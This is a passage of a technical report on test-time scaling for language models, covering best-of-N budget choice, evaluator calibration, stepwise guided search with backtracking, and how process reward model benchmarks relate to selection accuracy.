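To choose the budget N, Schweisthal and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw at each candidate budget. Their cautious rule selects the budget with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. With 95% bounds and enough logged prompts, the rule has at most about a 5% chance of selecting a budget that does worse than a single draw. In tests with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, it made fewer harmful choices than picking the budget with the highest estimated reward.

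This guarantee concerns average reward, so some types of prompt may still get worse answers. It also assumes that the logged prompts and answers are representative of later use, that the developer did not build the evaluator from the same logged data, and that different answers never receive the same score. Larger searches still require more sampling, because each pool must contain at least N − 1 fresh answers.

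The estimates become much less precise as N grows. In a synthetic test, the average width of a 95% confidence interval increased from 0.052 at N = 8 to 0.455 at N = 256. Among 1,000 logged answers, only about four would be in the top 1/256 of the generator's scores.

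## Must an evaluator's scores be calibrated, or only ranked correctly?

In best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters. If three answers to a question score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the third wins, and it still wins if the developer cubes the scores or multiplies them by 1,000. Any strictly increasing function leaves the winner unchanged, and the function can differ between questions. A system can therefore select perfectly with scores that are meaningless as probabilities. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) propose a way to calibrate process reward models, but they say that ranking candidates doesn't require calibration.

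A developer who runs plain best-of-N and cares only about the result needs an evaluator that ranks candidates correctly, but small changes to the procedure can make the sizes of the scores matter too. Weighted best-of-N, for example, adds up the scores of candidates that reach the same answer. Suppose one candidate answers 12 and scores 0.9, while two others answer 15 and score 0.5 each. The system submits 15, which has a total of 1.0 against 0.9. If the developer squares every score, the candidates keep the same ranking, but the system submits 12, which now has 0.81 against 0.50.

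### Uses that depend on the size of a score

A fixed acceptance threshold is the simplest case. The evaluator that scored good candidates 0.99 and bad ones 0.90 accepted all of them at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.95 would have separated them. A developer with labelled answers can therefore tune the threshold instead of calibrating the scores, though a new generator may require a new threshold.

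If the system may also abstain, the right threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank earns nothing. Submitting raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With that penalty, if an evaluator gives 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, the system will submit them and lose one point per answer on average.

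When wrong answers carry no penalty, the formula gives a threshold of zero. Iyengar found that requiring a coding agent's only attempt to score at least 0.5 cut the share of issues it resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Better calibration alone wouldn't have fixed this, because a patch with a 40% chance of being right is better than no patch. Iyengar's planner used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

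Some systems use scores to decide how many samples a task deserves. If each draw is right with probability p, Park and colleagues calculate that a chance C of getting at least one right answer takes

N = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) draws, rounded up.

For C = 99%, the system needs 7 draws when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. If the evaluator gives a score of 0.5 to a task where p is 0.1, the system stops after 7 draws, and its chance of having a right answer is 52% instead of 99%.

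Comparing answers across tasks also requires a common scale. Suppose a team has one patch for each of 100 issues and time to review only the 20 riskiest. If the evaluator scores one project's patches between 0.8 and 0.9 and another's between 0.3 and 0.4, regardless of quality, the reviewers will look only at the second project. Best-of-N within each issue would be unaffected.

When step scores are multiplied, changing them can change which solution wins, even if the steps are still ranked the same. Suppose one solution's steps score 0.9 and 0.9, and another's score 1.0 and 0.8. The first wins, 0.81 to 0.80. Raising every 0.8 to 0.85 doesn't change the ranking of the steps, but the second solution now wins, 0.85 to 0.81.

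Calibration also matters when a system shows the score to users. A programmer who sees "95% confident" beside a patch may merge it without reading it. If such patches are right 75% of the time, one in four of those merges is a mistake, when the programmer expected one in twenty.

### How far off the scores are

Researchers mostly use two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. To compute ECE, they sort answers into bands by score, take the gap between each band's average score and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower is better for both. The table applies them to three evaluators from the running example, where 30% of answers are right.

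| Scores given | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.79 if accepted, 0.05 if rejected | 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 if accepted, 0.90 if rejected | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so an improvement in it could come from either.

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. They had a generator finish each partial solution eight times and compared the evaluator's score with the share of completions that reached the correct answer. With R1-Qwen-7B as the generator, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 on MATH-500 and 0.51 on 60 harder problems from AIME. Overestimates made up 97% of the squared error on AIME. One likely reason is that the evaluator isn't given any information about which model will finish the solution, so its score is the same whether that model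 is strong or weak.

The researchers then fine-tuned the evaluator on solutions to 500 other problems to predict a range for the chance of success. This reduced the ECE on AIME to 0.07. A low ECE is easier to get when a generator nearly always fails, because the evaluator can give everything a low score, but the new scores also proved useful for setting sample counts. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of samples in brackets.

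| Generator | One try | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1) | 46.2% (41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1) | 62.2% (23) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1) | 83.7% (15) |

The original scores were so inflated that the system almost always stopped at one sample and lost the whole benefit of search. This is a harsh test, because the evaluator normally scores solution steps and here had to score a question before the generator had written any. With recalibrated scores, the system kept most of the benefit, but it used them only to set the number of samples and still chose the final answer with the original scores. Results on AIME were inconsistent. The adaptive system used almost as many samples as the fixed one, and scored 7 points higher with one generator and 9 points lower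 with another. These differences are probably mostly noise, since there were only 60 questions.

Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, apply one function to all scores. They often helped with weak generators, whose chances of success the evaluator overestimated fairly consistently, but they typically failed on AIME.

Better calibration can come with worse ranking. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to report confidence that matched how often their own sampled answers agreed. For one small model on MathQA, a set of maths questions, calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.13 to 0.04, but AUC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.79 to 0.66. They also had models stop sampling at the first answer above a confidence threshold. In nine comparisons with the original model's confidence scores, all with an average of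 16 samples per question, the new scores gained at most 0.6 points in eight and 6.0 in the ninth. Keeping the average number of samples equal removes the main harm of overconfidence, which is stopping too soon, so these small gains don't contradict Park and colleagues' results.

### Scores that mean different things on different tasks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a reward model's scores were comparable across prompts. It took ten prompts from a set of conversations with an assistant, scored 100 answers to each, and plotted every score against the answer's rank among the 100. If the scores shared a common scale, the points for every prompt would lie on the same line. For most prompts, the points were well away from that line, by varying amounts. Ten prompts and a plot don't give a precise estimate, but training a reward model only on comparisons between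 answers to the same prompt does little to put different prompts on one scale.

The paper's remedy is to replace each answer's score with its rank, the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. The researchers call this rank a calibrated reward, but it isn't the probability that the answer is right, since the best of 100 terrible answers still gets a value close to 1. They used these ranks to train models, where the size of a reward matters as well as its order. For a model that would later be used with best-of-4 sampling, training on e^(10 × rank) worked better than training on the rank itself, although both put the answers in the same order.

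Differences between tasks also distort measurements of ranking ability. An evaluator whose score depends only on the question might give 0.9 to all 100 answers to an easy question, of which 90 are right, and 0.1 to all 100 answers to a hard one, of which 10 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC over the 200 pooled answers is 0.90, the same as for the evaluator in the running example. But within each question its AUC is 0.50, so best-of-N becomes a random choice. It would still be excellent for deciding which questions need more samples.

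Real evaluators have both abilities. For the patch evaluator that Iyengar studied, pooling raised the AUC only from 0.75 to 0.79. The evaluator tended to score easier issues higher, with a correlation of 0.59 between an issue's average score and the share of attempts that solved it. Pooling caused larger errors in forecasts for LLM judges on GPQA. With 64 candidates, nine judge calls produced a gain of 4.8 points. A forecast from pooled acceptance rates predicted 10.0 points, while one that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

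### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest score introduces another error, even if the evaluator has no bias, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this for business decisions in *The optimizer's curse*. In their simplest case, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With ten options it is 1.54, and with 64 it is 2.34.

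An evaluator that is right on average about random answers can still overrate the answers it scores highest. The effect is smaller when the answers differ in true quality, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the paper's figures. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten answers is overrated by 1.09 on average, instead of 1.54.

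Smith and Winkler correct the bias with a Bayesian adjustment that shrinks each estimate towards the average, and shrinks noisier estimates more. When quality and noise have equal variance, it halves each score's distance from the average, which removes the bias without changing the winner. But the winner can change if some answers are harder to score than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer that scores 2 with a noise variance of 1 adjusts to 1.0, while one that scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 4 adjusts to 0.5. Calibration improves best-of-N here because the adjustment isn't the same function of the score for every answer.

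A score that equals the true chance of being right, given the question, already includes this adjustment and stays accurate after selection. When the candidates are independent draws, the other candidates' scores add no information about whether the selected one is right. But developers usually calibrate evaluators over many questions at once, which doesn't ensure that the scores are calibrated on each question.

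Suppose half the questions in the running example are easy and half are hard, and the generator is right 50% of the time on easy ones and 10% of the time on hard ones, which averages to the same 30%. The evaluator still accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Accepted answers are then right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. About three quarters of accepted answers come from easy questions, so 79% are right overall, and a score of 0.79 is calibrated. In a large search, however, nearly every question produces an accepted answer, so half the winners come from hard questions. Only 70% of the winners are right, but their scores are still 0.79.

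### Calibration on the chosen answers

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration only on the winning answers. A small reasoning model wrote 64 solutions to each of several hundred competition problems. One evaluator, called a probe, is a small network that scores each answer using the generator's internal representation of that answer. The paper's own evaluator, the Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV), uses the representations of all the candidates and the share of candidates that agree on each answer. The table shows results on MATH.

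| Candidates | Probe: accuracy | Probe: Brier score of winners | MSV: accuracy | MSV: Brier score of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.0% | 0.300 | 72.2% | 0.301 |
| 16 | 73.5% | 0.340 | 74.7% | 0.291 |
| 64 | 74.3% | 0.380 | 76.1% | 0.297 |

As the pool grew, the probe chose more correct answers, but its confidence in them became less reliable. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

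These Brier scores seem to be twice what they would be on the usual scale. With 64 candidates, scoring every winner 1.0 would give a Brier score of only 0.26 on the usual scale. If the reported scores are doubled, the probe's confidence at 64 candidates was about as informative as assigning 74% to every winner.

The pattern wasn't universal. The process reward model that Park and colleagues tested had a Brier score of about 0.32 on the MATH answers it chose, whatever the pool size. MSV's Brier score stayed flat on MATH but rose from 0.35 to 0.41 on AMC12, a set of 134 competition problems. On the answers MSV chose from 64 candidates, the expected calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.17 across the five problem sets, so even the improved confidence scores were often noticeably wrong.

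MSV may do better because the other candidates show how hard a question is. If they all disagree, the question is probably hard, and the score of 0.79 in the example above lacks this information. Kim and colleagues also attribute MSV's higher accuracy to better calibration, but best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so that gain must come from better ranking.

### Recalibrating on winners

A developer can correct the reported confidence without a new evaluator. They run the whole system on labelled questions, record each winning answer's score and whether the answer was right, and fit a function that converts a score into how often answers with that score are right. In the example with easy and hard questions, the system would then report 0.70 instead of 0.79.

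Each question provides only one winner, so measuring a success rate near 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 questions for each band of scores. The corrected figure is still an average, so the system would report 0.70 for every accepted winner, even though winners are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. Distinguishing easy questions from hard ones requires information about the question, such as agreement among the candidates.

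The correction also applies only to the search size at which the developer measured it. In the earlier example with rare overrated answers, the winner among 100 candidates is a careful, correct answer 86% of the time and an overrated wrong one 10% of the time. The overrated answers score highest, and the usual fitting methods don't allow the reported confidence to fall as the score rises, so the fitted function gives both groups the same confidence, about 90%. If the developer then searches 1,000 candidates without refitting, the system will still report about 90%, but only 37% of its answers will be right.

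## Does step-by-step search correct an evaluator's errors or compound them?

Best-of-N applies the evaluator once, to finished answers, while stepwise search applies it after every step. An ordinary beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. Suppose the search keeps a correct path with probability 0.95 at each step. The path then survives ten steps 60% of the time (0.95^10) and twenty steps 36% of the time. For the path to have a 95% chance of surviving twenty steps, the chance of dropping it at each step could be only about 1 in 400.

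The generator's mistakes compound too, which is the reason to search step by step. A generator that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time finishes a correct solution only 11% of the time. If several candidates at each step nearly always include a right one, a guided search that keeps a right candidate 95% of the time raises the success rate to 60%.

The comparison changes when the system produces many complete paths, and the result depends on whether the evaluator repeats its mistakes. The table gives the chance that at least one path is correct. In the last column, the evaluator always drops the correct path on the same 40% of problems.

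| Complete paths | Plain sampling | Guided, new errors each time | Guided, same errors each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 37% | 97% | 60% |
| 8 | 60% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 100% | 60% |

If the errors are new each time, a developer can run the search again. A real beam search falls between the last two columns because its paths share an evaluator and often share their first steps.

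### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Researchers studied a similar problem in game-playing programs more than forty years ago. A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and works backwards by minimax, which assumes that each player picks their best move.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, the choice of move approaches random as the search deepens, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The proof assumes that the evaluation function errs independently at every position. As minimax passes these scores back through more levels, all the available moves become likely to receive the same value, so the program has to pick among them at random. Beal and Pearl also investigated the effect (Nau, 1983).

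Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found pathology in a game that Pearl invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides who wins. The evaluation function counts the ones. Nau then changed only how the board is set up, so that a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, and called the result an incremental game. The table shows how often the program found the winning move in positions with ten moves left where one of its two moves won and the other lost.

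| Moves searched ahead | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 7 | 65.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |

Most of the decline in Pearl's game comes at the last depth before the search reaches the outcome, but the decline is more gradual when more moves are left.

Nau suggests that deeper search helps in chess partly because chess resembles the incremental game. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar strength, so the assumption of independence fails. Nau gives two reasons to doubt some readers' proposal that deeper search helps because evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of a game: this is also true in Pearl's game, and chess evaluators were notoriously inaccurate in endgames. Pearl's explanation, as Nau summarised it in 1983, was that the harm from deeper search disappears if some lines of play end early, as with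 a checkmate, because the program then knows their exact value.

Searching for a solution to a maths problem differs from both games, since there is no opponent and the search only ever looks for high scores. Partial solutions with the same beginning resemble one another, as positions in the incremental game do, but a single bad step can turn a good one into a dead end. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether guided search helps a language model. (Go programs play better with search too, though opponents have still beaten them through blind spots.)

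### Guided search against plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on each benchmark's training problems to serve as generators. They trained process reward models and outcome-supervised value models as evaluators. A value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer.

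Their beam search kept b partial solutions at each step and generated eight continuations of each. They compared the coverage of its b finished solutions with that of b independently sampled solutions. This comparison favors the search, which generates about eight times as many steps per finished solution.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model beat plain sampling by more than 20 points when each used one path. Plain sampling had overtaken it by the time each used 16 paths, and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search guided by the outcome-supervised evaluator fell behind plain sampling at four paths and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

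The table shows the search's coverage minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level. The held-out rows give results when the researchers left that level out of the training problems.

| Problems | Outcome-supervised, 1 path | Outcome-supervised, 32 paths | Process, 1 path | Process, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
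| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses mostly grow with difficulty, even though people use the method because hard problems have few correct solutions. This may be partly because neither method can lead by much on easy problems if both solve nearly all of them. On the held-out levels, the losses were clearly larger with the outcome-supervised evaluator, but only slightly larger with the process reward model. The generator hadn't trained on those levels either, so the extra loss isn't due to the evaluator alone.

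Yu, Li and Wang also looked for where failed searches went wrong. In these searches, the outcome-supervised evaluator kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a candidate as viable if the generator, continuing from it, reached the right answer in any of four attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77–89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search had viable candidates at some step and dropped them all. In the rest, the generator had failed to produce any viable candidates.

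This test probably overcounts the evaluator's errors. If the generator succeeds from a candidate only 5% of the time, that candidate still has a 56% chance of counting as viable after 16 attempts, so an evaluator that ranks it low hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Two other results are harder to dismiss. Replacing the top-eight rule with a nearly random choice made the search keep at least one viable candidate more often, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each held-out level. The eight highest-scoring candidates may resemble one another and so fail together. Finishing each candidate once and scoring the complete solution also helped, by 1.7 to 6.0 points. But these tests measured individual selections, so they don't show how many more problems a whole search would solve.

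The evaluators were also weak by later standards. The researchers suspect that noisy labels limited the performance of their process reward model, and they didn't try larger evaluators or more training data.

### When only one answer counts

Coverage is the right measure if a proof checker examines every finished solution, because the system then succeeds whenever one of them is correct. Without a checker, a system that must submit a single answer may lose most of the benefit of plain sampling's extra coverage when it chooses one. The search may finish with fewer distinct solutions but a larger share of correct ones. A search that trails by 20 points in coverage at 32 paths could therefore trail by less in accuracy, or not at all.

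In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of one submitted answer. They used a stronger pair of models, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the evaluator. The table shows averages over 23 sets of maths problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
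| Beam search with four paths | 71.9% |
| Most common answer of eight | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Coverage with eight samples was 79.8%. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. Greedy best-first search, which always extends whichever partial solution has the highest score, did far worse than the rest.

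Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree searches, and it relies least on early scores. It has the generator complete partial solutions, scores the completed ones, and passes the average scores back to the earlier steps. The correlation between the evaluator's scores and whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the final step, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also weaker on problem sets unlike those in the evaluator's training data.

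Cinquin and colleagues take the drop as evidence of faulty evaluation, but some drop would occur even with a perfect evaluator. If a partial solution has a 60% chance of success, a perfect evaluator will score it 0.6, and the solution may still succeed or fail. The comparison with best-of-8 is stronger evidence that the early scores added little, at least for this pair of models.

### How dead ends win

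Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how a search comes to select dead ends. They treat each score as a true value plus a limited bias plus random noise, with more noise at early steps. A search that keeps only the top candidate goes wrong if any dead end outscores every viable candidate, so each additional dead end makes it more likely that noise will push one to the top.

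Suppose only one candidate is viable and its true value exceeds that of the dead ends by two standard deviations of the evaluator's noise. The search picks a dead end 8% of the time when there is one dead end, 29% when there are seven and 62% when there are 63. This fits Yu, Li and Wang's finding that selection failed most often when viable candidates were scarce.

They also found that generating more candidates per step didn't help and sometimes hurt. Independent noise doesn't explain this, because with such noise the error rate in the example drops from 29% to 7% when the pool grows from one viable candidate and seven dead ends to eight viable candidates and 56 dead ends. The evaluator must make similar mistakes on similar candidates, or overrate some dead ends so badly that a large pool is likely to contain one.

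When a search keeps several paths, several errors must coincide before it fails, but this offers little protection if the paths are nearly the same. Joo and Klabjan propose keeping candidates that score well and also differ from one another, which requires no new training. They report an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, and better results than the other methods they tried in 14 of 16 settings.

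Step-by-step search can fail even when the evaluator judges each step accurately. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which beam search kept expanding a recurrence correctly but never reached the divisibility argument that the proof needed. Adding a prediction of the final outcome fixed this case. In another example, about the guide words at the top of a dictionary page, the evaluator itself was wrong. The most common answer among unguided samples was correct, but guidance led the system to a wrong one.

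Better evaluators do improve stepwise search. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained one that allows for recovery from mistakes. At each step it estimates the probability α that valid reasoning breaks and the probability β that faulty reasoning is repaired. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

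v(1 − α) + (1 − v)β.

With α = 0.05 and no repairs, the probability falls to 36% after twenty steps, as in the opening example. With β = 0.3, it levels off at about 86%. In beam search, this evaluator did 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, so at least part of guided search's weakness comes from the evaluator.

### Letting the search turn back

Once beam search has dropped a solution, later steps can no longer repair it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the search backtrack. The goal is to sample correct answers in the same proportions as the generator produces them, which is harder than finding one correct answer.

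If the evaluator gave the exact chance of success from every partial answer, a simple method would sample correct answers in the same proportions as the generator produces them. It would choose each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the evaluator's score for the result. Over a long answer, small errors in the scores can make these proportions badly wrong. Suppose the generator picks each letter of a string at random from "a", "b" and "c", with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no "c". If the evaluator scores partial strings ending in "a" 10% too high, the method chooses "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, a large shift given a standard deviation of only about 50. Every string is still correct, but the method samples almost entirely different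 strings from the ones it should.

In another example, the evaluator's score arrives one step late. It doesn't help with the current choice, so the method does no better than the generator alone. But a search that can backtrack can use the late score to tell whether the previous step was good.

The algorithm, VGB, adds a backward move:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the evaluator's score for the current partial answer.
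3. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the evaluator's score for the extended answer.
4. Choose one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

Suppose the current partial answer scores 0.6, and it has two equally likely continuations that score 0.8 and 0.4. Going back has a weight of 0.6, and the two continuations have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so the algorithm goes back half the time. If the continuations score only 0.2 and 0.1, it goes back 80% of the time. The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.

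The evaluator's errors at intermediate steps cancel in the long run. If it overrates a partial answer by some factor, the weight for moving into that answer and the weight for backing out of it both increase by that factor. How often the algorithm visits one complete answer compared with another therefore depends only on the generator's probability for each answer and their final scores.

This leads to a strong guarantee, provided that the final score is exact and every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. For an answer of H steps, the number of moves needed to bring the distribution of complete answers within δ of the target is on the order of

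H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ),

leaving out some logarithmic factors. An evaluator that is wrong by up to a factor of two (ε = 1) multiplies this bound by 16, but doesn't bias the result. The algorithm may stop at an incomplete answer and have to start again, which can add another factor of H, although a modified version avoids this.

The assumption of an exact final score can hold when a proof checker supplies the score, but most of the systems in this report use a learned evaluator at the end too, and backtracking can't correct its errors there. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires the scores to be accurate only on average over the target answers. It limits how unlikely the algorithm is to produce a typical target answer, but the limit is loose. With 32 steps and no evaluator error, the bound still allows a target answer to be about 15,000 times rarer than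 it should be, and up to 10% of the target's answers may be rarer still. A developer would then need best-of-N to pick out the good answers, and would again depend on the evaluator's final scores.

The experiments used small models and mostly measured whether the mix of answers was right. On the a, b, c task with a trained evaluator, VGB stayed closer to the target than the step-by-step method did, and its advantage grew with length. VGB also found correct answers in less time on a task where most scores were uninformative until a later step. When a small model had to complete strings of balanced brackets, no tested setting of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

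Tests with a pretrained language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, showed smaller gains. When the model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB produced a more accurate spread of lengths (an error of 69.8, against 92.2) but did about equally well on object types and the number of distinct tests. When the model wrote sentences without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini judged the VGB sentences more coherent. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits took extra computation. To save time, they also stopped VGB at the first complete answer, which the proofs don't cover.

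*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) later extended the method to models that fill in hidden words in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extended it to continuous outputs. The second paper varied only the size of the evaluator's errors. Its method matched the target about equally well at every error size, but needed more rounds when the errors were larger. A rival method that also revised its outputs repeatedly still produced them in the wrong proportions, so the benefit came from the specific rule for going back.

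## Do separate tests of the evaluator show what system tests miss?

Several of the experiments above used the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It came out of a project by the Qwen team at Alibaba in which two ways of testing an evaluator gave opposite rankings. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the project.

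### Three kinds of label, two rankings

The team trained the same kind of evaluator on step labels from three sources. For the first set, a model finished each of 860,000 solutions eight times from every step, and a step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. For the second, a large language model judged the steps of the same solutions directly. The third contained 264,000 examples from the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected.

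Each evaluator was then tested in two ways. In best-of-8, it chose one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem from seven maths benchmarks, and the choice counted as right if its final answer was right. In ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so an evaluator that approves every solution scores zero.

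| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2%, more than any of the three evaluators, and at least one of the eight answers was right for 74.7% of problems. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 scores would have chosen the completion labels, which produced the evaluator that was worst at finding errors.

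The evidence for the reversal is weak, because about 0.7 of the one-point spread in best-of-8 comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. On the other six, the three averages are within 0.4 points of each other. There is firmer evidence that best-of-8 scores hardly differed between evaluators that were 16 points apart at locating errors. On Omni-MATH, one of the harder problem sets in ProcessBench, the evaluator trained on completions found the error in 12% of flawed solutions and approved only 54% of sound ones. The evaluator trained on human labels found the error in 30% and approved 86%.

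The two tests sometimes agree. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the completions and the LLM judge agreed on where the first error was. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they trained on this filtered data, scored 67.6% in best-of-8, beating the majority vote, and 73.5 on ProcessBench. But at 72 billion parameters, their process reward model and an outcome reward model scored almost the same in best-of-8, at 69.3% and 68.9%, while their ProcessBench scores were 78.3 and 38.9. The outcome reward model wasn't built to locate errors, so its low ProcessBench score isn't a defect, but it does show that best-of-8 requires little skill at locating errors.

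### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Suppose one candidate reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and another reasons well until a slip in the last line gives the wrong answer. An evaluator that judges steps carefully should give both a low score and might choose either. An evaluator that only recognises plausible answers will choose the first and get full credit in best-of-8.

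ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested seven process reward models that other groups had released. None of them located the error in more than 28% of these solutions on average, and that average gives full weight to a benchmark with only seven such solutions. Counting every solution equally, the best of the seven found about 21%. The Qwen team's own two models found 56% and 66%. (Some of the same researchers built ProcessBench.)

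In four of the seven models, the lowest-scoring step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, and when an evaluator multiplies step scores, the lowest score most affects a solution's rank. Zhang and colleagues infer that tuning process reward models for best-of-N makes them judge answers rather than steps. But training on completions could produce the same pattern even without this tuning. A good estimate of the chance of success stays uncertain for most of a failed solution and falls to nearly zero when the wrong answer appears, so the last step gets the lowest score. Under either explanation, these models often reject a solution without identifying where it went wrong. That may do no harm in best-of-N, but beam search relies on scores for early steps, before the solution has reached an answer.

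Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions that various searches selected. The readers rejected a solution with a right answer if it skipped an essential step, broke a rule of logic, miscalculated or misunderstood the problem. In one rejected solution, a Llama model assumed three values of an unknown function and worked out the answer from them.

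Accuracy by this stricter standard generally rose as the searches grew, but it stayed below automatic accuracy at every size. Among right answers, flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and more common from general-purpose Llama models than from Qwen models trained for maths. Automatic grading inflated coverage the most. The large gap between coverage and best-of-N shrank greatly when people graded the solutions, so some of the right answers that a selector appears to miss come from flawed solutions. A skipped step can be a fault of presentation rather than of reasoning, and the study didn't include models trained to reason at length.

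Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, did test such models as graders. They prepared 1,001 maths solutions with correct answers but deliberately bad reasoning. In some they deleted a step or shuffled the order of the steps, and in others they removed a necessary fact from the question. The rest were circular arguments written by a model. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one of these, which included the claim that the number of trucks in a collection was "axiomatically mandated to be 20".

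| | Weakest of nine models | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Marks down a wrong solution with a right answer | 25.2% (o1) | 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) |

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves, and they marked down at least 97.4% of bad solutions with wrong answers. A comparison group of 195 people solved 80.8% of problems and marked down 74.5% of bad solutions with right answers, though they saw only grade-school problems.

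Sun and colleagues think the models often solve the problem first and then look for a matching answer. To test this in four open models, they replaced the internal activations for the right answer with those for an answer that was off by one. More than half of the verdicts flipped in every model, although the written reasoning was unchanged. The deleted steps are the most debatable part of the test, since people also did little better than chance on them. A missing step may not matter to a user who only wants the number, but it may contain the whole difficulty of a proof.

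### Benchmarks that predict selection

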